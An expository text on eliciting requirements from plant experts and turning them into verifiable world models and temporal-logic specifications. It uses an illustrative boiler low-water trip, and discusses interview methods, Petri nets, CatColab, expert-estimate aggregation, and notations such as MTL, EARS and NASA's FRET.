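In *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, Davis, Dieste and colleagues (2006) reviewed experiments on elicitation techniques and found that interviews, preferably structured, appeared to be among the most effective. Card sorting, ranking and thinking aloud tended to be less effective. Dieste, Lopez and Ramos updated the review with 13 more studies and again favoured interviews in most situations, although laddering and card sorting were sometimes more efficient.

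The evidence behind this is thin. Dieste and Juristo (2011), in *Systematic review and aggregation of empirical studies on elicitation techniques*, started from 564 publications and ended with 30 empirical studies. Together, these studies tested 43 techniques on 50 different measures. Dieste and Juristo could not pool the results statistically and instead drew 17 findings by comparing them.

Dieste and colleagues reviewed experiments that compared elicitation techniques. Experimenters had seldom repeated each other's studies exactly and often left out averages or variances, so the reviewers treated similar techniques as one and counted the studies for and against each claim. They found that laddering gathers fuller information than sorting, based on two studies in favour and one that found no difference. An earlier finding, that interviews and laddering take equally long, no longer held after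 one new study contradicted it. They also noticed that one experiment with inexperienced participants tended to find no difference between techniques where other experiments did. If that pattern is real, testing elicitation methods on students could hide differences that matter with plant engineers.

It is unclear whether an analyst's experience helps. Davis and colleagues found that it did not appear to matter. Hickey and Davis, in *Elicitation Technique Selection*, write that very experienced analysts seem to be more successful, and that novices often choose a technique because it is the only one they know or because it worked last time. Both could be true, because experience may help analysts choose a technique, and an experiment that assigns the technique would not measure that benefit.

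Overall, the reviews support starting with a structured interview, but they help much less with finding rare exceptions. Their measures include session length and quantity of information, and a technique can do well on both but still miss a fact that makes a proof worthless. Dieste and Juristo's 17 findings cover interviews, laddering, sorting and protocol analysis, but not walkthroughs of incidents. The case for asking about incidents therefore depends on how people remember exceptions rather than on these experiments.

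### An interview about false alarms

The analyst in the boiler example returns to the engineer's original answer, "If the level gets low, trip the burners quickly", and asks why the burners need to trip. The engineer says that the tubes will overheat if the water gets too low, which is the harm the trip should prevent. When the analyst asks what counts as low, the engineer says, "When the alarm goes, at −250." This answer is ambiguous because the engineer uses "the level" for both the gauge reading, which triggers the alarm, and the amount of water in the boiler, which affects whether the tubes overheat.

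The analyst asks whether the gauge is ever wrong. The engineer says, "It's a good gauge. We calibrate it every year." An analyst who stopped here would write down that the reading always matches the water level.

The next question is about an event: "When did the low-level alarm last sound with nothing wrong?" The engineer remembers an evening last winter when the turbine suddenly lost load. The alarm sounded and cleared before anyone reached the panel. "It does that," the engineer says. A sudden load change can lower the reading by 60 mm for 2 seconds, although the drum has lost no water. The operators all know this and ignore it.

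The obvious control rule, which trips the burners as soon as the reading passes −250 mm, is wrong. With these illustrative numbers, a reading of −200 mm dips to −260 mm when the load changes, so the controller would shut down a healthy boiler and cut off the town's power unnecessarily.

The question about accuracy had failed because the engineer doesn't consider the dip a fault in the gauge. The question about a false alarm didn't depend on that opinion. It was about a particular occasion, and the words "with nothing wrong" directed the engineer to cases in which the reading doesn't match the water.

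The analyst now needs to know where the 60 mm and the 2 seconds come from, because someone may remember 2 seconds when the plant's records show 5. If the records confirm both figures, the world model must allow the reading to fall 60 mm below the true level for up to 2 seconds after a load change. The control rule will probably need a short delay. At the engineer's earlier bound of 10 mm per second, the controller still has about 13 of its 15 seconds after waiting out the dip. The safety specification doesn't change, because the tubes still overheat at −400 mm.

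### When to stop asking

An analyst can never be sure of having heard everything, but one reasonable sign is that new interviews no longer change the world model, the control rule or the specification. This is weak evidence if the analyst has asked similar people the same questions, so the last few interviews should involve a different shift, trade or technique.

Comparing two people's lists gives a rough estimate of how many items both have missed. Suppose an operator names 12 exceptions to the gauge's normal behaviour, and a maintenance engineer, interviewed separately, names 10, including 8 of the operator's. The operator has named 80% of the engineer's exceptions. If the operator's 12 are also 80% of all exceptions, there are about 15 in total. The two lists together contain 14, so about one is still missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations from repeated catches in the same way.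 The estimate assumes that the two people remember independently, and it will be too low if people in both trades tend to overlook the same exceptions.

The analyst can check the world model against the plant's logs, which don't depend on anyone's memory. The model should allow every recorded alarm and trip, and if it rules one out, the analyst needs to talk to the experts again. The analyst should also have covered every mode of operation and every way the equipment can fail.

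All of these methods can miss rare events. An event that happens on average once in 20 years has about a 61% chance of not happening in a given ten years, so a whole crew with ten years' service may never have seen it. The analyst has to learn about such events from the designers, other plants with the same equipment, and accident reports.

How many more questions to ask depends on what the answers could change. If the proof would hold whether a pump takes three seconds to start or six, the analyst can record the wider range without asking the engineer for a more exact figure. By this standard, the boiler interview isn't finished, because nobody has yet asked the engineer whether the gauge that can read 60 mm too low may also read too high. That error would be more dangerous because it would hide a real loss of water.

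## Building the world model with experts

To turn the facts from the boiler interview into a world model, the analyst and the experts agree on a vocabulary, draw a boundary, sketch what causes what, choose a mathematical form, set the quantities and write down what the model leaves out. They go back and forth between these steps, because a sketch often reveals that two people have been using the same word for different things.

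### Agreeing on words

The engineer used "the level" for both the water and the gauge. A short glossary separates them and records what the controller can sense (the boiler and all its numbers remain illustrative):

| Term | Meaning | Unit | Can the controller sense it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True level | Height of the water in the drum | mm | No |
| Reading | What the gauge shows | mm | Yes |
| Feedwater flow | Water that the pumps add | kg/s | Yes |
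| Steam flow | Steam that leaves for the turbine | kg/s | Yes |

Software can enforce an agreed vocabulary. ARIA's *Changing the frame* uses "frame" for the concepts and rules within which people build a model, and gives an example using US flight records. The records have separate tables for tickets, one-way journeys and single flights. Each flight belongs to a journey and each journey to a ticket, but the records also link every flight directly to a ticket. The direct link and the link through the journey ought to lead to the same ticket. Once the modeller states this as a rule, the software checks every record against it. A language model can suggest more such rules, and many but not all of its suggestions fit the data. For the boiler, a useful rule would forbid control rules from mentioning the true level.

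A glossary won't settle every misunderstanding. *Formal scientific modeling*, a workshop summary from the American Institute of Mathematics, reports that participants considered whether disciplines fail to combine their models because they represent assumptions, uncertainty and causes in incompatible ways, not just because they use different terms. For instance, operators may think of a pump as either running or stopped, while maintenance staff think of it as wearing out gradually. Both are right, and the analyst has to decide which description the safety specification needs.

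### Drawing the boundary

The model should include anything that can change the water, the reading or the burners in the time that matters. The electricity grid can stay outside the boundary, but the model has to allow the load to change at any moment because demand from the grid can jump.

Shared equipment is easy to leave out of the world model by mistake. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two redundant parts each fail with probability 1/n, both fail with probability 1/n², provided the failures are independent. Two feed pumps that each fail on one day in 1,000 would fail together on one day in a million. If both run off the same electrical supply, a fault in that supply stops both, and the true figure may be closer to one in 1,000. The maintenance engineer knows about the supply but has no reason to mention it when looking at a drawing that shows only pumps and pipes.

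Modellers can also simplify what lies inside the boundary. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The hardest thing to model was the bat's soft rubber hitting the ball, which the developers approximated with three extra springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but nobody had certified how much the springs' behaviour could differ from the real rubber's. A boiler model can use similar shortcuts only if somebody can put a limit on the error.

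### Three kinds of diagram

Diagrams let experts correct a model without reading its equations. A stock-and-flow diagram shows quantities that build up and run down. A box represents a stock, such as the water in the drum, and a thick arrow represents a flow into or out of it. Feedwater enters the drum and steam leaves. If the drum also has a drain valve, the engineer can see that an arrow is missing. The analyst reads the same picture as an equation:

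rate of change of water = feedwater flow − steam flow.

Petri nets are good for modelling events and limited resources. Circles called places hold tokens, and the arrangement of tokens is the state of the system. Bars called transitions remove tokens from some places and add tokens to others. *SDCPNs* (ARIA, 2026) builds a Petri net for a customer's liquid nitrogen tank, which resembles the boiler's drum. The tank can hold 54 units and starts with 42. When the level falls to 15, the supplier sends a tanker with 12 more.

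In a variant that sounds equivalent, the supplier reorders each time the customer has used 8 units. This net has a deadlock because heat leaking through the walls also boils nitrogen away, and the supplier's count ignores this loss. The tank can run dry before the customer has used 8 units since the last order. The customer then can't use any more, so the count never reaches 8 and no tanker comes. The check finds the deadlock only because somebody who knew about the boil-off put it in the net.

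Causal graphs contain less detail. Their arrows run from causes to effects without showing the size of the effect, so experts can draw them before anyone has numbers. They matter for safety because a controller intervenes in the plant. *What Today’s "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) distinguishes predicting what is likely to happen from working out what would happen if somebody changed the conditions. The boiler's records would show that high feedwater flow goes with low water, because operators add water when the level drops. A program that mistook this correlation for causation would cut the feedwater to raise the level. An operator shown a graph with an arrow from high feedwater flow to low water would see at once that it pointed the wrong way.

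Experts can correct such arrows, but there is little evidence on how well they do it. In *CausalChat* (2024), three public health experts tried a tool that uses a language model to help people refine causal graphs. Their practice graph had two unresolved links and one that pointed the wrong way. All three praised the tool for generating ideas, and one said it prompted experts to consider things they might overlook, but these opinions do not show that the resulting graphs were correct.

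### Building a model as a group

In group model building, people who know different parts of a system draw one diagram together while a facilitator asks questions. They name the factors that matter, link them with arrows, and mark each arrow plus or minus to show whether an increase in one factor raises or lowers the other. The result is a causal loop diagram, in which a closed chain of arrows is a feedback loop.

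Osgood (2025) describes a session in Saskatoon, Canada, about what drives homelessness. The participants had experienced it themselves, most of them recently. They split into two teams, and each team drew a diagram in one and a half to two hours. Researchers helped run the discussion, but the participants chose the variables, the arrows and the signs. Osgood planned to search the diagrams for feedback loops afterwards, first separately and then combined.

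People don't need mathematical training to produce such a diagram. However, Osgood does not report testing whether the diagrams were accurate, and a plus or minus sign gives only the direction of an effect, not a rate in millimetres per second. Dividing people into teams would also help at the boiler. If the operators drew one diagram and the designers another, a junior operator would not have to contradict a senior designer in public, and the analyst could use the differences between the drawings to decide what to ask next.

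### CatColab as a modelling language

Osgood's group chose CatColab for the later stages. This browser-based software from the Topos Institute draws on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures relate and combine. Patterson (2024) says the aim is to make this kind of modelling accessible to people with no training in category theory or in mathematics generally.

Topos Institute's *CatColab* explains that a user begins by choosing a "logic", which determines what kinds of things a model may contain, such as stocks and flows in one logic or places and transitions in another. The user then declares the parts of the model one at a time, with ordinary text in between, so an engineer can write the reason for an arrow next to it. Simulations and other analyses are kept separate from the model, so running one does not change what the experts agreed on.

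CatColab also lets people build parts of a model separately and join them. *Categories for epidemiology* (2023) describes an earlier tool, ModelCollab, that did this for stock-and-flow diagrams, mainly for disease modellers. Topos Institute's *CatColab v0.6* (2026) added the same ability to CatColab, where users join two models by declaring that a stock in one is the same as a stock in the other. The release notes give the example of a food chain made from two copies of a predator–prey loop, one with rabbits eating grass and the other with foxes eating rabbits.

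An operator could model the boiler's drum while a burner specialist models the fire. When people join the two models, they may connect quantities that only sound the same. *Compositional System Dynamics* (Li, Patterson and colleagues, 2025) suggests requiring the joined quantities to have identical units. This would stop someone from connecting kilograms to millimetres, but the glossary is still necessary because the true level and the reading are both in millimetres and could still be confused.

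### What happened when epidemiologists tried it

In January 2026, epidemiologists, public health modellers and category theorists spent five days at a workshop summarised by the American Institute of Mathematics. The organisers gave them an imaginary outbreak in Pasadena, and three groups each modelled a different question: how much medicine to order, whom to vaccinate, and how to divide a limited budget between treatment, vaccination and education. According to the institute, the exercise was the highlight of the week because it exposed practical difficulties and clarified how modellers from different disciplines need to communicate. The summary lists usability and validation among the remaining problems. It doesn't compare the groups' models with ones built in the usual way, so it can't show that the new methods produce better models.

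In *Why build a categorical model?*, Hosgood (2026), one of the organisers, gives a more detailed account. He took a published model of how the immune system responds to respiratory viruses and rebuilt its six equations as a diagram because he wanted something that experts could point at and say "this sounds wrong".

The exercise revealed choices that were not visible in the equations. In the model, infected cells die, produce new virus and produce interferon, a substance that interferes with viruses, all at rates proportional to the number of infected cells. Hosgood could draw this as one, two or three processes and get the same equations. The difference might matter a great deal to a biologist. If cells release virus by bursting, for example, death and release are one event, and a drug that prevented the death would also prevent the release. The boiler's engineer must similarly choose whether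 to draw the loss of two feed pumps as one event or two.

Hosgood also lists his own mistakes. He drew arrows between the wrong boxes, created a box for "inteferon" beside one for "interferon", and discovered a missing term when he counted the boxes and the total didn't match the equations. He says he often made mistakes when converting diagrams into equations, and on one slide the infection terms have the opposite signs from those in the published model. Software that generates the equations automatically can prevent conversion errors, but a wrong arrow in the diagram will still produce wrong equations.

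### Choosing the mathematical form

A more expressive form of model can make proof harder. If a plain Petri net has finitely many states, software can list every state the tank could reach and prove that none of them is bad. But a plain Petri net does not represent how long anything takes, so software cannot use it to check whether the tanker will arrive in time.

ARIA therefore adds features to the nitrogen net one at a time. With timing and a second customer added, the shared tanker can arrive too late. In a bad case, it needs up to 9 hours to finish its delivery, about 4 to drive home and about 6 to reach the first customer, or 19 hours in all. That customer's remaining 16 units last only about 17 hours. Further additions let tokens carry data, such as which gas a tanker holds, and let levels and pressures change continuously. The full version can also include random noise. Two Dutch researchers,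 Everdij and Blom, developed this kind of net in the early 2000s to estimate the probability of mid-air collisions.

Each addition makes safety harder to prove. ARIA notes that once the tokens carry continuous quantities, software can't list all the states, and extending formal guarantees to such models is an open research problem. Randomness also weakens what can be proved. The net with timing gives the tanker an average journey of 6 hours, but the distribution has no maximum, so a journey might occasionally take a day. "The tank never runs dry" is then false, and the analyst can prove at most that it rarely runs dry. If the expert knows that a tanker always arrives within 12 hours, the analyst should put that limit in the model.

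The boiler's analyst wants to know only whether the water can reach −400 mm before the fire goes out, and a simple inequality is enough for that. If the true level is −250 mm when the controller detects the problem and never falls faster than r millimetres per second, then after t seconds

true level ≥ −250 − r × t.

The formula needs no description of steam bubbles or drum pressure. It does need a value for r that the level will never exceed.

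### Asking for a range

Earlier, the engineer was sure that the water level never fell faster than 10 mm per second. When the analyst asks what happens if the boiler loses all its feedwater at full load, the engineer says that 10 was for a boiler with at least one pump running, and that with none running it would be "about 25".

A single number doesn't show how unsure the engineer is, so the analyst asks for a range. It helps to ask for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best guess, since people who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it. The analyst can then challenge the upper end by asking, "Suppose the log showed 40. What would have happened?" If the engineer can think of a cause, the range was too narrow.

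Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that when people give ranges that should contain the true value nine times out of ten, the value falls outside much more often than one time in ten. Specialists are overconfident in this way too.

### Combining several experts' estimates

Suppose an operator estimates 15 to 25 mm per second and a designer estimates 20 to 35. Two well-known methods for combining such estimates treat the disagreement very differently.

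Cooke's classical model weights experts by their performance on test questions. The analyst knows the answers, perhaps from plant logs, but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, with a 5% chance that the truth lies below the low value and a 5% chance that it lies above the high one. Over many questions, the true values should fall into a well-calibrated expert's four intervals in the proportions 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, miss these proportions by at least as much as this expert did. An information score rewards narrow ranges, and the expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Experts whose calibration is too poor may get no weight.

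Calibration usually affects the weights more than information does. Suppose the true answers to ten test questions fall into the operator's four intervals 0, 5, 4 and 1 times, and into the designer's 3, 2, 2 and 3 times. The operator's calibration score is about 0.68 and the designer's is about 0.002. Even if the designer's information score is twice as high, the operator gets more than 99% of the weight.

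SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, combines experts' judgments through discussion. The experts first study the same evidence and make their judgments separately. A facilitator then shows them the results and asks them to explain their differences. After the discussion, they agree on one distribution, which should describe what a rational and impartial observer would believe after hearing it. SHELF doesn't require test questions, but a forceful expert can sway the group.

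Cooke's method has the advantage of weighting experts by their record of right and wrong answers. In comparisons using past panels, these performance weights have generally done better than equal weights. The improvement is smaller and more disputed on questions that weren't used to set the weights.

Discussion is probably better for the boiler's r. The plant's logs can supply test questions about ordinary shifts, which the operator knows well, but total loss of feedwater at full load may never have happened there. The weights above would almost eliminate the designer's figure of 35 because of answers about ordinary shifts. In a discussion, the designer could explain that 35 comes from the heat of the burners at full fire, and the operator might accept that no shift had ever tested that figure.

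Neither method produces a strict limit. If 35 is the top of a 90% range, there is still a 5% chance that the true rate is higher, so a proof that relies on 35 has a 5% chance of resting on a false assumption. The analyst needs to find out whether the designer means "I'd be surprised by more than 35" or "the burners cannot boil water any faster than that", because only the second supports a claim that something always holds.

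### Vague but not wrong

A safe model may be vague, but it must not exclude anything that can really happen. Specialists call such a model a sound over-approximation. Let R be the set of all courses of events that the real boiler can produce, M the set that the model allows, and G the set that the safety specification accepts. The verifier proves that everything in M is also in G. If everything in R is also in M, it follows that everything in R is in G, and the real boiler is safe:

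R ⊆ M and M ⊆ G, therefore R ⊆ G.

Checking that R ⊆ M is validation, so the experts have to do it. Extra events in M don't invalidate the argument, but the conclusion can be false if M omits even one real event.

Averaging the two ranges can be dangerous. Their upper ends, 25 and 35, average 30, but a model capped at 30 mm per second excludes rates that the designer believes possible. Unless somebody can show that the designer is wrong, the model should allow everything from 15 to 35 mm per second.

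The difference matters because the controller has only 150 mm between the alarm at −250 mm and the damage at −400 mm. The water falls that far in 6 seconds at 25 mm per second and in about 4.3 seconds at 35 mm per second. Both figures rest on the simplifying assumption that the water stops falling as soon as the burners trip.

### The cost of a wide range

Now suppose the controller waits 2 seconds to check that a low reading isn't one of the false dips that follow a load change, and the fuel valve then takes 3 seconds to close. The fire goes out 5 seconds after the water level falls past −250 mm.

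| Fastest fall allowed by the model | Time to fall 150 mm | True level after 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mm/s | 6 seconds | −375 mm |
| 30 mm/s | 5 seconds | −400 mm |
| 35 mm/s | about 4.3 seconds | −425 mm |

The controller is provably safe if the rate stays below 30 mm per second. The proof fails if the assumed range reaches 35, even if the real boiler's rate never exceeds 25.

Several cautious assumptions together can make the problem much worse. If the model also allows the gauge to read 60 mm too high, the true level may already be −310 mm when the alarm sounds. At 35 mm per second, the remaining 90 mm last about 2.6 seconds, less than the valve needs to close. Tripping at −160 mm would restore the proof, but a boiler whose level passes −160 mm on ordinary days would keep shutting down. With enough allowances of this kind, the verifier can approve a boiler only if its burners are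 off.

The experts can often narrow a range without guessing. Here they only need to agree on whether the rate can reach 30 mm per second, which a calculation or a careful test might settle. They may also know that two extremes never occur together. If 35 mm per second is possible only at full load and the limit at half load is 20 mm per second, the model should link the rate to the load, so that the controller has to react faster only at full load. New equipment can also help. With a second gauge that isn't subject to the dips, the controller would not need to wait, and the water would be at −355 mm after 3 seconds at 35 mm per second.

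The analyst must not narrow the range just because the proof failed. A busy team will be tempted to replace 35 with 29, and the verifier would accept the new number. Any change to a range should come with a reason that the person who gave the original figure has seen.

### Writing down what is missing

Every model leaves things out, and the experts can object only to omissions they know about, so disclosing the gaps is better than leaving them unmarked in a tidy diagram. ARIA states that customers in its nitrogen model use gas at a constant rate and that the weather has no effect on boil-off. Hosgood's final diagram has warning signs on two processes that he had not managed to represent properly.

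The boiler's list of omissions would include burst tubes, start-up and maintenance. For each omission, the analyst should record who accepted it and what observation would show that it matters. The analyst should also note whether each simplification makes the model more or less cautious. Assuming the water level always falls at the fastest possible rate makes it more cautious, but assuming the fall stops when the burners trip makes it less so, because hot steel keeps boiling water for a while after the fire is out. At 25 mm per second, the water was at −375 mm when the burners went out, so a further fall of 25 mm would reach the tubes' limit. Before anyone relies on the proof, the engineer needs to say how far the level drops after a trip.

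## Writing a constraint in a notation the engineer can read

After the interview about false alarms, the boiler's engineer and the analyst replace "If the level gets low, trip the burners quickly" with "If the reading stays below −250 mm for 3 seconds, the burners must trip within 5 seconds." The numbers are still illustrative. The 3-second requirement is meant to keep the false dips that follow a load change from tripping the burners.

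Most people would accept this sentence, but it is unclear whether the 5 seconds start at the first low reading or at the end of the 3 seconds.

### Two readings of the boiler rule

Let *low* be true whenever the reading is below −250 mm, and let *trip* be true whenever the burners are out. If the 5 seconds start at the first low reading, the rule in temporal logic is

G(G[0,3] low → F[3,5] trip).

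If they start at the end of the 3 seconds, it is

G(G[0,3] low → F[3,8] trip).

G ("globally") means "always" and F ("finally") means "eventually". Numbers in brackets limit an operator to a period, in seconds from the moment under consideration. Logicians call temporal logic with such limits metric temporal logic, or MTL. The first formula breaks down as follows:

- The outer G makes the rule apply at every moment.
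- G[0,3] low means that the reading is low at every moment from now until 3 seconds from now.
- The arrow → means "if … then".
- F[3,5] trip means that the burners are out at some moment between 3 and 5 seconds from now.

The formula refers to readings that come after the first low one, but the controller doesn't have to predict them. The trip isn't due until at least 3 seconds have passed, and by then the controller has all the readings it needs.

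The table compares the water level at the latest permitted trip with the tubes' limit of −400 mm, for the two rates of fall that the experts disagreed about. As before, it assumes that the gauge is right and that the water stops falling when the burners go out.

| Rule | Latest trip after the first low reading | True level at 25 mm/s | True level at 35 mm/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| F[3,5] | 5 seconds | −375 mm | −425 mm |
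| F[3,8] | 8 seconds | −450 mm | −530 mm |

The first reading is safe only at the lower rate, and the second is safe at neither.

### Six ways to write it

Instead of writing such formulas by hand, an engineer can use ready-made patterns, restricted English (such as the EARS templates or NASA's FRETISH), drawings, or sketches in which the engineer leaves gaps for software to fill.

| Notation | What the engineer must learn | What it can express | How it tends to fail |
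|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal logic | Symbols and their exact definitions | Almost any rule about time | A small slip produces a different valid rule |
| Patterns | Which pattern fits, and over what period | Common kinds of rule | The engineer picks a near miss |
| EARS | A few sentence forms | Whatever English can | Ambiguity survives, because there is no formula |
| FRETISH | Sentence fields and their defaults | Rules that fit its templates | Undefined names and silent defaults look finished |
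| Drawings | The drawing conventions | Rules about signals, limits and times | A wrong drawing still yields a valid formula |
| Sketches | Enough logic to write the outline | Whatever fits the outline | Too few examples leave several answers |

Temporal logic is the hardest of these to check by eye. If the analyst types "and" in place of the arrow, the boiler formula requires the reading to be low all the time. If the outer G is missing, the rule applies only at the moment the controller starts up. Both formulas are grammatical, so a syntax check won't catch either mistake. Ferrari and Spoletini (2025), in *Formal requirements engineering and large language models*, say that formal requirements remain largely confined to critical and complex systems because they require specialised knowledge.

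### Specification patterns

Most rules about time follow a few common patterns, so an engineer can pick a pattern and fill in the names. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett published the best-known catalogue in 1999, in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*. It includes patterns for something that must never happen, something that must always hold, and something that must follow an event. The last is the response pattern, G(P → F Q), and the boiler rule is a response with a time limit. Other researchers later added time limits and versions in structured English.

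Each pattern also has a scope, which is the part of the system's life in which it applies. Scopes save the most work, because they make formulas complicated very quickly. Suppose the burners must stay unlit between the start of maintenance and the sign-off. The standard formula is

G((start ∧ ¬signoff ∧ F signoff) → (¬lit U signoff)),

where ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and U means "until". Few plant engineers could write this, but many could choose "never, between start and sign-off" from a menu.

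However, the formula includes "F signoff", so it applies only if the sign-off eventually comes. If the maintenance crew never signs off, the rule allows anyone to light the burners with people inside the boiler. The catalogue has another scope, "after … until", that covers this case, but an engineer has to know that the two scopes differ.

It is unclear how often people choose the wrong pattern. *Specification Engineering* (Chechik, Kang and colleagues) summarises a September 2025 seminar talk in which Shahar Maoz pointed out that researchers have hardly studied whether patterns are easy to learn or effective to use. That is surprising, since patterns were introduced more than 25 years ago to make temporal logic easier.

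### Restricted English, and how FRET works

EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, came out of work on aircraft engines at Rolls-Royce. It has a handful of sentence forms, each with its own keyword. "When" introduces an event, "while" a continuing state, and "if … then" something unwanted. The boiler rule might become "When the reading has been below −250 mm for 3 seconds, the controller shall trip the burners within 5 seconds." An engineer can learn the forms in an afternoon, and they force the writer to name a trigger and the part that has to act. But EARS doesn't attach a formula to the sentence, so an analyst still has to decide when the 5 seconds start.

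FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, does attach one. NASA's Ames Research Center develops it as open-source software, and its restricted English, FRETISH, borrows from both EARS and the patterns. A sentence has up to six parts, of which the component, the word "shall" and the response are compulsory:

| Part | Question it answers | In the boiler rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | In which modes does the rule apply? | (left out) |
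| Condition | What sets it off? | if low_for_3s |
| Component | Which part must act? | Controller |
| Shall | (fixed word) | shall |
| Timing | When must it act? | within 5 seconds |
| Response | What must then be true? | satisfy trip |

The condition has to be true or false at each moment, so the analyst first defines low_for_3s, a variable that is true when the reading has been low throughout the last 3 seconds. The analyst keeps the engineer's own sentence in a comment field beside the FRETISH version.

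FRET then ignores the particular names and notes only what kind of scope, condition and timing the sentence uses. The result is a template key, here [null, trigger, within]: no stated scope, a condition that sets the rule off, and a deadline. In 2021 there were 160 templates, the product of eight kinds of scope, two of condition and ten of timing. FRET fills in the matching template and produces a formula. In simplified form it is

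G(start(low_for_3s) → F[0,5] trip),

where start(low_for_3s) is true at the moment when low_for_3s changes from false to true, or if it is already true when the system starts.

According to *Monitoring ROS2* (2022), FRET writes each formula in two versions, one looking forward in time and one looking back. The backward version is useful for software that monitors a running plant, because such software has only past readings. FRET also explains the formula in words and in a diagram, and it has a simulator for trying out a course of events. The analyst can then export the rule to a verifier or generate a monitor from it. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), which uses FRET for a robot that helps people dress, also describes an optional probability field for rules that need to hold only with a given probability, and a realisability check that tests whether any controller could meet the requirements.

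In FRETISH, the boiler requirement has only the more dangerous meaning. The deadline runs from when the condition becomes true, at the end of the 3 seconds, so the burners may stay lit for 8 seconds after the first low reading. If the engineer meant 5 seconds from that reading, the requirement should say "within 2 seconds". FRET's diagram marks where the triggering condition occurs, so an engineer who studies it has a fair chance of noticing the difference.

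If the writer leaves out the scope, the rule applies in every mode, including maintenance with the drum empty. If the writer leaves out the timing, FRET defaults to "eventually", so a controller that tripped the burners a week later would comply. The rule is triggered only when low_for_3s becomes true, so it doesn't forbid relighting the burners while the reading is still low. By contrast, the two MTL formulas above apply at every moment and would forbid the burners from staying lit. FRET now also has a "continual" condition for rules that apply as long as the condition holds.

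### An aircraft engine controller in FRETISH

*FRETting about Requirements* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed report of FRET in industry, and it comes from a team that had no part in developing the tool. The team worked with an aerospace company on the software that controls an airliner's engine. The company supplied 14 requirements in English and 20 test cases. Over ten months of monthly one-hour meetings, with extra ones as needed, the team turned these into 42 FRETISH requirements, one for each of the original 14 plus 28 more detailed "child" requirements.

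The first of the 14 was "Under sensor faults, while tracking pilot commands, control objectives shall be satisfied", followed by some examples of objectives. The team's first translation turned each phrase into a variable: if sensorfaults and trackingPilotCommands are true, the controller shall satisfy controlObjectives. This has an exact formula but hardly any content, because nobody had defined the three variables. The translation did show the team what to ask about.

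The answers changed the requirement a good deal. "Control objectives" meant how long the engine takes to settle after a change, how far it overshoots, and how much error remains. "Sensor faults" meant that a sensor was too far from its normal value or gave no value at all. "Tracking pilot commands", which half of the requirements used, had a precise meaning that was lost in drafting. The team also learned that the response had to hold only while the gap between the desired and observed values was within two limits, a condition the English version omitted. Farrell and colleagues admit that they had misunderstood some of the text before these discussions.

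The company's staff found the FRETISH version "much more clear" and said the tool "forces you to think about the actual meaning" of the English. This is encouraging, but the staff already knew other formal tools, so a boiler engineer might find FRETISH harder. The study also had no comparison group. Ten hours of patient questions about the English text might have uncovered many of the same gaps without FRET.

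Clear notation didn't guarantee a faithful translation either. In one of the published test cases for the first requirement, a sensor deviates by *at most* R per cent from its normal value. The corresponding FRETISH condition holds when the value is *more than* R away, and treats R as an amount instead of a percentage. The company's staff checked the FRETISH version and may have intended the change, but a reader with only the two documents can't tell which is right.

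FRETISH has no way to say "for every sensor", so the team relied on a naming convention. They also had to repeat long conditions in many requirements and correct each copy by hand when something changed. FRET records that one requirement is the child of another but doesn't check that the child fits its parent.

In *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025) compare this project with three others. For a lung ventilator, they formalised 121 of 142 requirements, but some of the rest could not be expressed in FRETISH. They also found changes between modes awkward to describe. For a robot arm that grasps spent rocket stages, monitors built from the requirements revealed mistakes in the requirements. None of the four projects used the "within" timing, so they are poor evidence about the kind of deadline the boiler needs.

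### Drawings and sketches

A drawing can show where a deadline starts. For the boiler, it might show the reading crossing a line at −250 mm, a 3-second band in which it stays below the line, and a second band in which the burners must go out. The engineer would have to choose where the second band starts, and so choose between the two interpretations.

Hoxha, Mavridis and Fainekos (2015), in *ViSpec*, present a graphical tool for people with no training in formal logic. It translates what the user draws into an MTL formula, which other software can use to test a system. In a usability study, both experts and non-experts were able to write specifications with it. That is a fairly weak result by itself, since a person can use a tool comfortably and still draw the wrong rule. Fainekos (2015) sought a more demanding comparison, inviting MTL experts to take a half-hour survey to find out whether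 untrained users with ViSpec could express the same requirements as accurately as experts in the same time. That is closer to what a power company would need to know before letting its engineers draw their own rules.

Sketching suits an engineer who knows the outline of a rule but not all its details. *Specification sketching for Linear Temporal Logic* (Lutz, Neider and Roy, 2022) introduced *temporal logic sketching*, in which the engineer writes a formula with gaps and supplies examples of behaviour that the rule should allow or forbid. An algorithm then looks for a way to fill the gaps that agrees with every example. Deciding whether such a completion exists is in NP, which means that a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, although finding one may take very long in bad cases. Lutz and colleagues wrote two algorithms that use a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make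 a logical formula true, and tested the idea with a prototype.

Their original version has no clock times, but Neider, one of its inventors, has since surveyed sketching for MTL and several other logics. With MTL, the boiler's sketch could be

G(G[0,3] low → F[3,?] trip).

Suppose the engineer approves a recording in which the burners go out 4 seconds after the first low reading and stay out, and rejects one in which they go out after 8. Limits of 4, 5, 6 and 7 seconds all fit both examples. If the algorithm returns 5, the rule is unsafe at 35 mm per second, even though both answers were correct. A third example, with a trip after 5 seconds, would make the engineer consider the case that matters.

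Whoever chooses the examples therefore strongly influences the result. A single wrong label can also rule out the right formula, or leave no formula that fits. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025), a survey of methods that learn formulas from examples, includes one that combines templates with a tolerance for errors in the data. This tolerance would help with faulty recordings, but it would be a drawback when the one example that doesn't fit is a real and dangerous exception.

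### One rule at a time, or one part at a time

A boiler needs dozens of rules, and the order in which people write them affects how easily they can find mistakes. In work that Chechik and colleagues also summarise, Maoz, Ringert and Dor Ma'ayan compared an incremental approach, in which people check the specification as they add to it, with a modular one, in which they divide it into parts and develop each separately.

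The participants wrote specifications for reactive synthesis, in which software builds a controller from rules written in temporal logic. If the rules conflict, no controller can satisfy them all, and the specification is unrealisable. The researchers analysed the participants' Slack messages and software logs, and independent experts reviewed the finished specifications.

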